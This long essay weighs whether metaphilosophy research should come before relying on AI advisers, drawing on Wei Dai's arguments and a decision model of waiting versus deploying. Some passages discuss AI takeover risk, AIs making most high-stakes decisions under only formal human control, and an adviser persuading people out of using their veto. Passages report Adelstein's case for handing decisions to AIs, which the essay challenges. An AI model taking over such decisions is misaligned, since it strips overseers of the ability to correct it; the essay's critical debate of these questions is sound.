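One commenter doubted that leaders would stop for any problem, however legible. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. In another discussion, a critic told Dai that AI companies would not use a solution to metaphilosophy even if they had one, because the market rewards other things. These objections weaken the claim that legibility would delay deployment. They do not affect the prediction of neglect, which only requires funders and researchers to overlook the same problems as leaders.

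The first commenter also suspected that many problems are neglected for good reason, and that legibility may be a fairly good guide to importance. Dai's distinction doesn't rule this out, because unimportant problems are also hard to explain to a busy executive. The fact that few people understand a problem is therefore not evidence that it deserves more work.

Dai says his attempts to explain these problems have reached few people beyond LessWrong. That has begun to change. His June 2026 interview with Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, covered "illegible problems" among other topics.

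### The word

In a July 2026 discussion, a critic who wanted someone to work on Dai's concern told him that "metaphilosophy" was a bad name for it. The critic argued that the word triggers people's clumsy intuitions about philosophy, and that it doesn't distinguish the new project from the metaphilosophy of Plato, Kant and many others. The critic also said that the man who uses the word is already a stock character whom people try to avoid. The critic suggested alternatives, including "rigorous epistemology" and "taking responsibility", but admitted that they were not obvious improvements.

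Leahy had made a similar point about the subject as a whole. He thought that advocating something so strange would reduce the credibility he could use to promote more practical causes. Dai asked whether talking about it with someone had ever backfired on him. Leahy didn't describe such a case, but said that these topics seem alien to anyone even slightly outside the communities where he and Dai discuss them.

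The 2024 competition didn't use the word "metaphilosophy" and attracted 90 entries, which is weak evidence that the name matters. But it also offered prize money, so nobody can tell how much the wording helped.

Any count of metaphilosophy researchers depends on the field's name. One researcher told Dai in 2023 that a theory of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, was a better place to start than metaphilosophy. With such a theory, researchers could model agents that reason about philosophical questions and so answer special cases of Dai's question. Another participant noted that many people who share Dai's worry would avoid the word "philosophy" and talk about concept formation or metacognition (thinking about thinking) instead, so a search for "metaphilosophy" would miss them.

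### What small numbers can show

The field might be tiny because people have overlooked a subject that deserves more work. But it would also be tiny if capable people had looked at the subject and seen no way to make progress, or had correctly judged that other work matters more. If each of these possibilities makes a tiny field 90% likely, then learning that the field is tiny does not change their relative odds.

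It would help to know how many people have considered the question. The 99% of academic philosophers who, according to Ord, have never heard of the subject can't have rejected it, so they don't work on it because they don't know about it. Almost any unusual idea is unknown to most academics, so their ignorance is little evidence of whether the subject is a good one.

The views of people who know the arguments are more informative, but they are mixed. Of the four researchers Dai described, two expected someone or something else to take care of the problem and two thought it deserved attention. A philosopher who left academia for AI safety told Dai that he had seriously considered the questions on Dai's list. He expected that each would require a great deal of reading and probably a book, and that he would still not have an answer he was confident in or could persuade other philosophers to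 accept. He also saw little appetite for such work among AI researchers. His first reason concerns tractability, while the second concerns demand, which would be just as low for a valuable subject that people had overlooked.

A survey could distinguish these possibilities better by asking AI safety researchers and philosophers to state the case for metaphilosophy in their own words, then say whether they would work on it for the same pay and status they have now. If most could not state the case, that would suggest neglect. If they stated it well but still preferred other work, their reasons would show whether they doubted the subject's importance or their chances of success.

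A funder could learn more about why so few researchers work on metaphilosophy by paying twenty capable people to work on it for five years. If hardly anyone applied at a good salary, the shortage would have causes beyond a lack of funding. If strong applicants took the jobs and made no progress, that would be much better evidence that the problem is intractable than Dai's ten years of working mostly alone.

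## Whether the research is tractable and what early progress would look like

Nobody has hired those twenty researchers, so evidence about their chances has to come from earlier attempts, such as Dai's. His progress on metaphilosophy was slow, and he got further with probability and decision theory. That is some reason to think metaphilosophy is harder, although he said in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he wasn't sure how hard the problem was. But one person's slow progress is only weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose a lone researcher would fail to solve a solvable problem within ten years 80% of the time, and would always fail on an unsolvable one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing ten years of failure, be only about 56% confident that the problem is unsolvable.

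In a draft that he posted below *Reminder morality is unsolved*, Dai worried that readers thought the philosophical problems he considered most important for AI were relatively technical ones, such as decision theory, where people can largely see what a solution would look like and have to work out the details. The draft's title named metaethics and metaphilosophy instead. Dai has also said that working directly on the philosophical problems in AI safety is very hard and probably a worse use of philosophers' time than making them legible.

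Philosophers' long disagreement about method is also discouraging. Descartes, Kant and the logical positivists of the 1920s each tried to give philosophy a secure method, and none of them won lasting agreement. Williamson began publishing his recommendations in 2006, and the 2025 talk *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* still disputed them.

This history is mostly evidence about the methods philosophers had. A participant in a discussion with Dai argued that academic philosophers lacked the right tools, and that restating their problems in terms of theoretical computer science finally makes them tractable. A critic replied that this would remove everything that made people care about the problems and leave "uninteresting formal exercises".

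Both could find support in the work of Claude Shannon, who in 1948 gave an exact measure of information. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether it is a love letter or a share price. Engineers have relied on this measure ever since. But Shannon deliberately left out meaning, so his work did not answer the philosophical question of how a signal can mean anything.

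### How Turing settled what a method is

Alan Turing's analysis of computation kept much more of the original question. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method of deciding whether any given statement in a standard system of logic is valid, meaning true however one interprets its non-logical terms. If someone had produced such a method, mathematicians would have recognised it as they recognised long division. But to prove that none existed, they first had to say what a method was, and they could only offer near-synonyms such as "mechanical" and "definite".

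One natural idea was to start with simple calculations that always finish, add rules for combining them, and count whatever can be built this way as calculable. But suppose someone can list all the resulting functions in order as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. She can then define a new one:

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

To calculate g(5), she finds the fifth function on the list, applies it to 5 and adds one. So g is calculable, but the definition leaves it out, because g differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and so on for every function on the list.

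Alonzo Church proposed a better definition, based on a notation for functions he had invented. It turned out to be right, but Kurt Gödel was not convinced at first because he saw no reason for that notation to cover every possible method.

Turing gave the reason in 1936 by asking what a person does when she calculates with pencil and squared paper. She can tell apart only a limited number of symbols and take in only a few squares at a glance. Her next step depends on the symbols she sees and on which of a limited number of states of mind she is in. At each step she changes a symbol or moves her attention a short way. A machine with a finite table of rules can do all of this, so it can carry out any calculation she can do by rote.

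The trick with g doesn't refute Turing's definition either, because some of his machines run forever. If the kth machine computes g, then g(k) would have to equal g(k) + 1, which is impossible for a number, but there is no contradiction if the machine never finishes when given k. A method for telling which machines finish would let us skip those that don't, and the contradiction would return, so the halting problem has no general solution. Turing then showed that a solution to Hilbert and Ackermann's problem would also solve the halting problem, so their problem has no solution either.

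Nobody could prove that Turing's definition of computability was correct, since it connects an exact idea to an informal one. People, including Gödel, accepted it because they could check each premise against their own experience of doing sums. Its agreement with Church's definition also helped, and nobody has since found a method of calculation that Turing machines can't carry out.

Metaphilosophers start from a worse position than mathematicians did before Turing. Mathematicians already agreed in nearly every case on what counted as a method. They accepted long division, for example, and rejected inspired guessing. Philosophers agree on far fewer examples of good reasoning. Mathematicians also had a precise question that they could not answer without defining "method". A philosophical equivalent might be whether any fair procedure could lead a council member who cares about total well-being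 and one who cares about average well-being to the same settlement rule. To prove that none could, researchers would have to say what makes a procedure fair.

The timing of Turing's result is more encouraging. Leibniz imagined settling disputes by calculation in the seventeenth century, and little came of the idea for two hundred years, but Turing answered Hilbert and Ackermann's question only eight years after they posed it. A long period without progress therefore doesn't prove that a solution is far away. But we can't conclude from Turing's success that one is near, because people remember him and forget most of those who failed to make other vague ideas precise.

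### Where people have started

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, recommended starting with a theory of agents. In her comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, she sketched some models that such a theory might include. One might be of an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Another might be of an agent that learns to put its intuitions into words, which she describes as translating them from an opaque internal language into one that others can read.

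She also suggests how a formal model might represent the three parts of her informal test for philosophical answers, which are parsimony, intuition and consistency. Parsimony would be a preference for simple hypotheses, as in Solomonoff induction. Intuition would be reasoning in the agent's core that the agent can't inspect, and consistency might be a method it had learned for testing hypotheses.

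Kosoy doubts that philosophy is a natural category. She thinks it consists of whatever subjects still lack agreed criteria for success, for reasons that may be partly coincidental. If so, researchers shouldn't expect one theory to cover it all, and may have to settle for models of special cases. Her approach has the practical advantage that mathematicians can check theorems about agents even if they disagree about ethics. Another commenter in the same discussion thought work on agents and related subjects had made slow but visible progress. But nobody has yet used this work to settle a disputed question about how to do philosophy.

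Thane Ruthenis's prize-winning essay for AI Impacts gives a definition of philosophical reasoning itself. He thinks its core is the discovery of new "ontologies", sets of concepts that divide a subject into parts that people can study separately. His formal version uses low-level variables L₁ to Lₙ, which describe a system in detail, and a summary H. A good summary makes the details approximately independent of one another:

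P(L₁, …, Lₙ | H) ≈ P(L₁ | H) × … × P(Lₙ | H)

For example, the details might be the motions of small patches of a spinning gear. Someone who measures one patch learns a lot about how the others are moving, but if she already knows how fast the whole gear is turning, she learns almost nothing more about them. Ruthenis regards finding H as philosophical reasoning and using it afterwards as ordinary expertise. A good H must also work for new examples. Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, but had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals, so it failed this test.

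He defines wisdom as knowledge of how one's own ways of thinking tend to turn out. For example, a reader decides at one in the morning that one more chapter will do no harm. She is right about that chapter, but she keeps making the same judgement until 6:40. The next week she remembers where this reasoning led and goes to bed.

Ruthenis calls parts of his account of wisdom fairly shaky, and his account of philosophy has trouble with ethics. He treats moral intuitions as data and general values as the summary, but acknowledges that people must first decide which intuitions to include. He would leave out violent impulses, for instance. The council's members disagree about whether to include their reactions to huge populations. His definition could help them summarise their values after they had settled that.

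A third line of work tries to identify which philosophical questions can't wait. One researcher describes "wisdom concepts", which affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake but which nobody can clearly verify. They include the standards for good philosophy, how to form beliefs, how to make decisions, and how to allow for possibilities one hasn't thought of. The researcher would not leave all of these to AI, because the first AIs people rely on will shape the views of their successors, and nobody knows whether an AI that is trustworthy and good at checkable tasks will also have sound attitudes to these questions.

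Metaphilosophy research has so far produced a long list of questions and few answers, but it is still useful. Suppose an AI commits itself to doing whatever the wisest possible version of itself would have wanted at the start, and defines that version as one that keeps its present rules for assigning probabilities. If it later concludes that those rules were a mistake, its commitment still binds it to them. A developer who had read this example could write a less rigid commitment without knowing which rules were right.

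Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post looks for episodes in which somebody became dramatically less confused and turned an untestable question into a technical one. The examples include Wittgenstein and the neuroscientist David Marr, who both noticed that people often tackle a problem at the wrong level of abstraction. Marr separated the questions of what a brain computes, how it does so, and what its cells do, so answering one need not answer the others. The commenter gives only a handful of examples, all of them successes. Researchers would learn more by pairing each success with a failure that looked just as promising at the time, such as phlogiston.

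### Relying on ideas that nobody has broken

In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai draws on cryptography to advise AI developers on what to do while this work is unfinished. When he was an intern at a software company, someone in another department had invented a way to generate random-looking numbers for a product and insisted on using it instead of an established method. Dai had no experience of breaking such systems, but he quickly found a way to predict the output, and the inventor gave up. Such experiences are so common that cryptographers tell everyone, "don't roll your own crypto". People may invent new methods, but they should not deploy them until experts have reviewed them extensively and agree that they are probably secure.

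Dai wants AI researchers to treat their philosophical ideas the same way. He admits this will be harder for them. A codebreaker can demonstrate a break, but a philosopher can usually show only that a view has a surprising consequence, which its defenders can accept. Philosophers also have no standard library of trusted answers to use instead.

One commenter thought this difference undermined the analogy, since no well-studied theory in metaethics has survived every attack. Dai replied that the two fields are alike because people easily become overconfident in both. He pointed out that many philosophers confidently hold incompatible views, and that people have explored very little of the enormous space of possible arguments. Someone else correctly remarked that people are just as overconfident when they stick to their first intuitions as when they accept strange consequences, but this supports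 Dai's advice.

Dai's advice that people not rely on their own metaethics also poses a problem for his own project, since they would have the same reason to distrust a new metaphilosophy. He would require the same extensive review for both. He thinks a breakthrough that everyone can accept is more likely in metaphilosophy than in metaethics only because people have worked on it less, so easy discoveries may remain. He still doesn't think one is very likely, and he recommends trying mainly to people who are unusually well suited to the work.

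His first suggestion is therefore to design AI so that safety doesn't depend on a controversial answer. For each plausible position that people now hold, designers would explain why the outcome would be good, or at least acceptable, if that position were true. For example, the council could compare three sets of instructions for its adviser under moral realism and under anti-realism, which denies that moral claims can be true independently of what anyone thinks.

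| Instructions | If realism is true | If anti-realism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently enact the members' present values | Any moral mistake they have made becomes permanent | They get what they value now |
| Find the moral truth and enforce it | They get the right rule, if the adviser reasons well | The adviser enforces a rule that no moral truth supports and that they may hate |
| Postpone the vote for ten years and study the arguments | They have time to discover a mistake | They keep the final say |

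Postponement is acceptable in both cases, but it isn't free. Suppose that enacting the members' present values would be worth 100 points under anti-realism and 10 under realism, while postponement would be worth 80 under either. If p is the probability of anti-realism, enacting their values is better on average only when

100p + 10(1 − p) > 80

which requires p to be above about 78%. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% anti-realism, so few neutral observers would be that confident. Someone who had rolled her own metaethics might be.

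A design can also depend on a philosophical position without anyone noticing. Dai's example is noncognitivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. He interprets it as implying that people can't be wrong about their values. He thinks alignment researchers who ignore how people should reflect on their values are in effect assuming this view, and that the result could be disastrous if the view is false.

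*Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* (2023) considers a design that might seem neutral, in which people tell an aligned AI to do all the thinking about metaethics that they would otherwise do themselves. Its author was mostly convinced that this would work if the AI was at least as good at metaethics as those people were. But people who hold different positions may also disagree about whether the AI meets that condition. Postponement is safe only if no government launches its ships in the meantime and the adviser doesn't mislead the members while they study.

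### Signs of early progress

A full theory may be decades away, so funders and researchers need some way to tell whether the work is making progress. One good sign would be a standard for judging arguments that experts with opposed views accept before they know which side it favours. This would suggest that the standard doesn't just restate one side's position. But everyone can agree to a standard as vague as "be consistent and hear your opponents", so researchers should also check whether the standard changes people's judgments. They could ask twenty utilitarians and twenty of their critics to rate the same arguments with and without it, and see whether it brings the two groups' ratings closer together.

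Agreeing on what a dispute is about would be a start. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post suggested that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are asking which choice is most useful in that situation, while those who take one box are asking what the most useful general decision procedure would choose. If both sides accepted this description, they would know where they differed, but a player would still have to choose which question to act on.

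Researchers could also test a theory of good philosophy on historical cases. They might build it from the cases of Turing and Shannon, then use it to sort twenty other proposals, ten that succeeded and ten that failed. Getting fifteen or more right would be evidence that the theory had found something general, since random guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. The main danger is hindsight, because people who know how each proposal turned out could build the answers into the theory or apply it generously. An AI trained only on text from before each proposal could do the sorting with less of this risk.

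The council would benefit most from a test that separates sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. Forethought has discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, since it is hard to evaluate work above one's own level. Researchers could start with arguments that people can already evaluate. They could pay skilled writers to produce a set of equally convincing arguments, half of them containing a known error, and check whether judges who use the test find more of the errors than judges who don't. Success would give philosophers something closer to the clean break that Dai demonstrated as an intern, but it would not show that the test catches errors no human writer would think of.

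The first sign of progress might be a philosophical result that leads a developer to change an AI's design. For example, a company might remove a permanent commitment from its system after learning how such a commitment can preserve a mistaken rule. This would show that the research was precise enough to use, but it would be weaker evidence that the research was correct, since bad philosophy can persuade engineers too. Developers should therefore record what they expect the change to achieve and check whether it does.

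### How narrow should the work be?

All of the signs above depend on researchers being able to break the problem into manageable pieces. In the July 2026 discussion about the word "metaphilosophy", people disagreed about whether they should. One participant had no objection to some metaphilosophy, but thought it had to aim for dramatically less than solving every problem or finding a perfect foundation for everything. They thought that larger goal was either impossible or, in most cases, out of reach without superintelligence. They also worried that people would define an unsolvable problem and then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as a pause in AI development. They thought better philosophy combined with politics, including bargains between people with different values, could perhaps secure 80 to 90% of the future's value.

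The critic who disliked the word answered that researchers who narrow the scope too early fall back on the strategies they wanted an alternative to. The reason for the research is that people's methods of judging the existing plan may be badly wrong. If they use the same methods to decide which questions are tractable, they may discard the important ones. The critic still wanted most people to work on problems that looked tractable, and asked only that a balanced set of projects include some work on this concern.

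They disagree only slightly about effort, since neither proposed moving most researchers into the field. Their disagreement about method is more serious. For example, the estimate that a bargain would secure 80 to 90% of the future's value depends on how that value is measured, and supporters of total and average well-being would measure it differently.

Turing's case suggests a way to narrow the work without this drawback. Hilbert and Ackermann asked a narrow question, but Turing was free to rethink what a method was, and his answer applied to every calculation. A commenter in the 2023 discussion similarly preferred to start with a set of interesting questions and see later whether they belonged together. The council's researchers could spend five years studying only whether intuitions about huge populations count as evidence, as long as they were allowed to conclude that "evidence" is the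 wrong way to think about intuitions.

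## Choosing an order when time is short

A five-year study helps only a council that can wait five years. If an impatient government might launch its ships in the meantime, or a careless developer might build something dangerous, the council could lose the future it wants to protect.

### A simple model of waiting

The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured any of its numbers. It assumes that the future goes either well or badly, and it uses four probabilities:

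- a is the chance that the future goes well if people rely on AI-assisted reflection without progress in metaphilosophy.
- b is the chance that it goes well if they make that progress first.
- s is the chance that waiting yields the progress.
- d is the chance that waiting itself loses the good outcome, for example because a less careful developer acts first.

If nothing goes wrong during the wait, the chance of a good future is a + s(b − a), since progress raises it from a to b and arrives with probability s. Waiting is therefore better when

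(1 − d)(a + s(b − a)) > a

When a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, setting s = 0.1 makes the second bracket 0.53, and waiting is better only if d is below about 5.7%. If s = 0.5, the bracket is 0.65 and the threshold rises to about 23%. Even if progress were certain, waiting would be better only if d were below 37.5%.

Most of the disagreements in this debate are about one of the four letters.

| Letter | Reasons to think it is high | Reasons to think it is low |
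|---|---|---|
| a | A corrigible AI helps people find and fix their mistakes | AI may speed up technology and persuasion more than philosophy |
| b | A shared standard would let people check an AI's reasoning | Companies might ignore a solution, or people might not recognise it |
| s | Few people have tried, so easy discoveries may remain | Comparable fields have taken decades and are still unfinished |
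| d | Rivals keep working while careful developers wait | Every developer might join the pause |

Shah and Dai mainly disagreed about a. Leahy's suspicion that there is nothing to solve concerns b. In the extreme case, b equals a and waiting is never worth any risk. His view that other work is more urgent is partly about d.

People who are more pessimistic about AI should accept more risk from waiting, even if they expect metaphilosophy to help by the same amount. With a = 0.2, b = 0.5 and s = 0.1, progress still adds 0.3, but waiting is now worthwhile whenever d is below about 13%, because they have less to lose. Two council members could therefore agree that d is 10%, and agree about how tractable the research is and how dangerous the rivals are, but still vote differently on whether to wait.

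### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that some people can study metaphilosophy while others build corrigible advisers. If this parallel research has a 5% chance of succeeding in time, relying on AI without a delay has a 51.5% chance of going well instead of 50%. Waiting with s = 0.1 is then better only when d is below about 2.8%.

The calculation also leaves out engineers' work during the wait, which might make the adviser more reliably corrigible and so favours waiting. If waiting alone raised a from 0.5 to 0.6, with b still at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the council could accept a d of up to about 19%.

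The model also treats the wait as one fixed period, although s and d both grow with its length. With the original a and b, a year of waiting that carries a 1% risk is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 1.7% chance of producing the progress. A council could check this every year and stop waiting when the chance of progress no longer justified the risk. It could also rely on its adviser for rules that expire in ten years but not for permanent ones, an option the model leaves out.

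### A long pause

Dai's first choice is a long pause in AI development, together with work on enhancing human intelligence. AI takeover is only one of his reasons. He thinks that without a pause of perhaps several decades, people will probably fail to solve at least one of several other problems. They may need to understand consciousness before they can tell which AIs deserve moral concern. AI may naturally concentrate power in a few hands. Defending people against AI persuasion may require metaphilosophy.

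A pause by every developer would raise s by giving researchers more time. It would also remove the main source of d, because no careless developer would be left to act first. If only the careful developers paused, d would rise.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* offers an older version of this idea, which is to protect the present course of human philosophy as people would protect a machine they relied on but couldn't copy. Dai mentions halting technological progress for this purpose, either through global coordination or through a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could impose the halt on everyone else. Such a lead would create the kind of concentrated power that zhukeepa feared, since one group would control the conditions under which everyone else did philosophy.

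Protecting the process doesn't require a theory of good philosophy, but it is worth doing only if the process leads to good results. Dai himself thinks people are bad at philosophy and mostly don't know it. Enhancing their intelligence might fix that, but it would also change the process that the halt was supposed to protect.

One critic of Dai's argument doubted that decades would be enough. People have worked for centuries on the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. Another critic thought that politics could achieve at most a "speed bump", much too short to help. The first objection is about s, and the second is that the council may not have this option. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have at least tried to describe, in Plan A, how governments could delay superintelligence. He discussed the plan on a Lawfare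 podcast in August 2026.

People who want a pause also disagree about when to have it. Someone argued to Dai that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI is capable enough to help with the problems. Will MacAskill also preferred to pause later, after AI reaches human level. This surprised Dai, because MacAskill expects that humanity, if it survives, will achieve only a small fraction of the value it could. Dai answered that there can be more than one pause, and that an early one would build institutions and a precedent for later ones. He also expected that by then AI would be far better at coding, science and manipulating people than at philosophy. It might even slow philosophy down by producing bad arguments that people find convincing.

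But he has noticed that AI might instead speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers mostly don't have to wait for experimental results. He wasn't sure what followed from this. If it is right, the case for a later pause is stronger than he allows, although faster work in philosophy only helps if somebody can tell whether it is good.

Another participant asked Dai how he would spend $1 billion on AI labour at the critical time if there were no pause. He said good strategic advice would help a lot, starting with advice on what to ask. He thought an AI's competence at strategy might then matter more than its competence at philosophy, since people are also terrible at high-level strategy. So even the best-known advocate of metaphilosophy might not put it first when time is short.

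### At least one researcher

According to the portfolio argument, a balanced set of projects should include some metaphilosophy, which is a much smaller demand than a pause. The critic who disliked the word "metaphilosophy" supported this argument in the July 2026 discussion, asking whether even one full-time researcher would be too many.

The other participant accepted the principle. They thought people should concentrate on politics if aligning AI is hard, and on a mixture of politics and philosophy if it is easy, with philosophy never dominating. They also thought Forethought was already doing a kind of metaphilosophy in its research on large-scale AI strategy. The supporter replied that this was not what Dai meant. The supporter seems to be right about the difference, because Forethought has published a good deal on whether AIs can do philosophy, but looking for a general theory of good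 philosophical reasoning is a separate project.

This policy adds nothing to d, because nobody has to stop anything. Its cost is whatever the researcher would otherwise have done. If one person raises the chance of timely progress by a tenth of a percentage point, and progress is worth 0.3 as before, that person adds

0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

to the chance of a good future, or three in ten thousand. This is tiny, but it should be compared with what the same person would add as the three-hundredth researcher in the rest of AI safety, and that may be tinier still. The first few people in a field usually have easier discoveries to make.

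The argument is convincing for one researcher or ten, but it gets weaker as the field grows. It also doesn't answer the council's main question, which is how far to trust its adviser while the researcher works.

### Institutions that can still steer

MacAskill (2026) proposes in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that people aim for "viatopia", a stopping point from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up. He contrasts this approach with designing a utopia, which has a bad record, and with fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

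Under MacAskill's precise and demanding definition, a viatopia has at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. He provisionally lists ten features that might help, including material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, many options left open, and public deliberation in which better arguments win over time. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but he doesn't think a viatopia has to last long, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking in a short time.

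In his interview with Wiblin, he compared this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a process that left room for experiment instead of fixing an outcome. A council that followed him would first work out how to make, test and repeal settlement rules, and would leave the first-come rule alone until then.

Dai objected in a comment that this still needs agreement on how to reflect. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't easily build institutions that favour the better ones. He thinks most people lack the raw mental capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI will probably make this worse, or not improve it enough. He therefore calls for a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that everyone finds convincing. He added that people partly use moral views to compete for status, which progress in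 philosophy might not fix, and that they rarely admit this because admitting it lowers their status.

The objection concerns two of MacAskill's ten features, reflection and deliberation. The governments on the council could avoid war and keep the settlement rule repealable without agreeing on how to do ethics. But a peaceful, rich society with all its options open could still talk itself into a terrible choice. Dai has found a real gap in MacAskill's definition, because nobody can say whether such a society meets it without estimating how well the society would reflect.

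Another commenter, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. They may be better at parts of it, because it is easier to see that a rule nobody can repeal is dangerous than to say what the best rule would be. Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentrated power. MacAskill told Wiblin a month later that he strongly favoured distributing power, because any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflecting.

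One reader proposed a version that might avoid Dai's objection. Governments would prevent monopolies, tax activities that harm others, redistribute income and otherwise let markets determine the future, so nobody would have to agree about ethics. Toby Ord answered that an efficient market guarantees much less than people think. It only ensures that no one can gain without someone else losing, which can be true while billions of people stay poor. Preventing that poverty would depend largely on redistribution, and voters who disagree about population ethics would disagree about who should receive the money. Digital minds that own nothing would have no influence on such a market unless somebody first decided that they count morally.

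### Handing the decisions over

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects that AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at reasoning, and faster. Speed matters most when time is short, because if technology advances very quickly, the chance to make some decisions may pass before a human can think about them.

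He is confident because of how much he thinks is at stake. He compares a world optimised for the right values, a world that follows a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and a world that no moral theory guides, which he expects if humans stay in charge. He guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Human control would then achieve less than 1% of the possible value. If there are no moral facts to discover, he wants AIs to pursue the compromise, giving each theory a share of the votes equal to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection.

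Adelstein argues against a human veto by saying that a beginner with a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would only make Carlsen play worse. But we know Carlsen is better because he wins. No such record exists for population ethics, so a council without a standard can't tell whether its veto would block a good decision or prevent a mistake. Adelstein also argues that people would often ignore correct moral advice, since he says few people who conclude that eating meat is wrong give it up. If he is right, a standard that everyone accepted would change behaviour less than supporters of metaphilosophy hope, which lowers b.

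He would not hand over to the AIs yet. He first wants strong evidence that they are aligned, good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their present values, stable in their preferences, intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and successful at smaller tasks such as running a company. Requiring them to be good at philosophy brings him close to the research-first position. He would check this with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. He and Dai disagree mainly about whether those checks are good enough.

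They also see different dangers in waiting. Adelstein says he is writing mainly about whether to hand over, not when, but he is wary of short-term measures against a handover because they make it less likely ever to happen. For him, d includes the chance that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

The obvious worry about giving power to AI is lock-in. Adelstein replies that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and that an early handover should include a legal process, something like a constitutional convention, for people to take back control. This process would protect the council only if the AIs honoured it and the members could recognise when to use it. Members who had spent years hearing excellent arguments from the AIs might never see a need to use it.

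Another participant in Dai's discussion of what to do without a pause thought Claude already reasons better about philosophy than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, and so favoured handing philosophical thinking to AIs. Dai pointed out that AIs may tell different people very different things, and wondered what answers Musk was getting from Grok, his company's chatbot.

People might also hand over important choices to AI without deciding to. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a "decision-handoff", in which humans keep formal control while AI makes the important choices. A programmer does this on a small scale when she gives an AI a goal and accepts its suggestions unless they look insane. On a larger scale, the essay cites a point in the AI 2027 scenario, an imagined course of AI development, when superintelligent AIs obey an oversight committee but make basically all the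 most important decisions. The council could likewise hand over its choices by properly voting through every rule its adviser drafted.

### The time available in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AIs pursuing their own goals would be in charge and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

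Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen on a podcast a week later, put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless the industry slowed down. He wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which might take six to twelve months, and admitted that few people shared this view. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that he also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution themselves during a period of very rapid improvement.

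Three years is a short time for metaphilosophy research. Even if a breakthrough were certain within thirty years and equally likely in each year, three years of work would have only a 10% chance of producing it, which is the lower value of s used above. A one-year halt for security would add a fourth year and raise the chance to about 13%.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal adds no time until companies agree to it, but if they did, the time available would depend on how long the safeguards took and could be much longer than three years.

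A few days earlier, Axios had reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

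None of them gave a date, but the deadline depends on who has the final say. The council can go on studying population ethics after superintelligence arrives if humans keep the final say, but if it lets its adviser decide, it has only until it hands over the decision.
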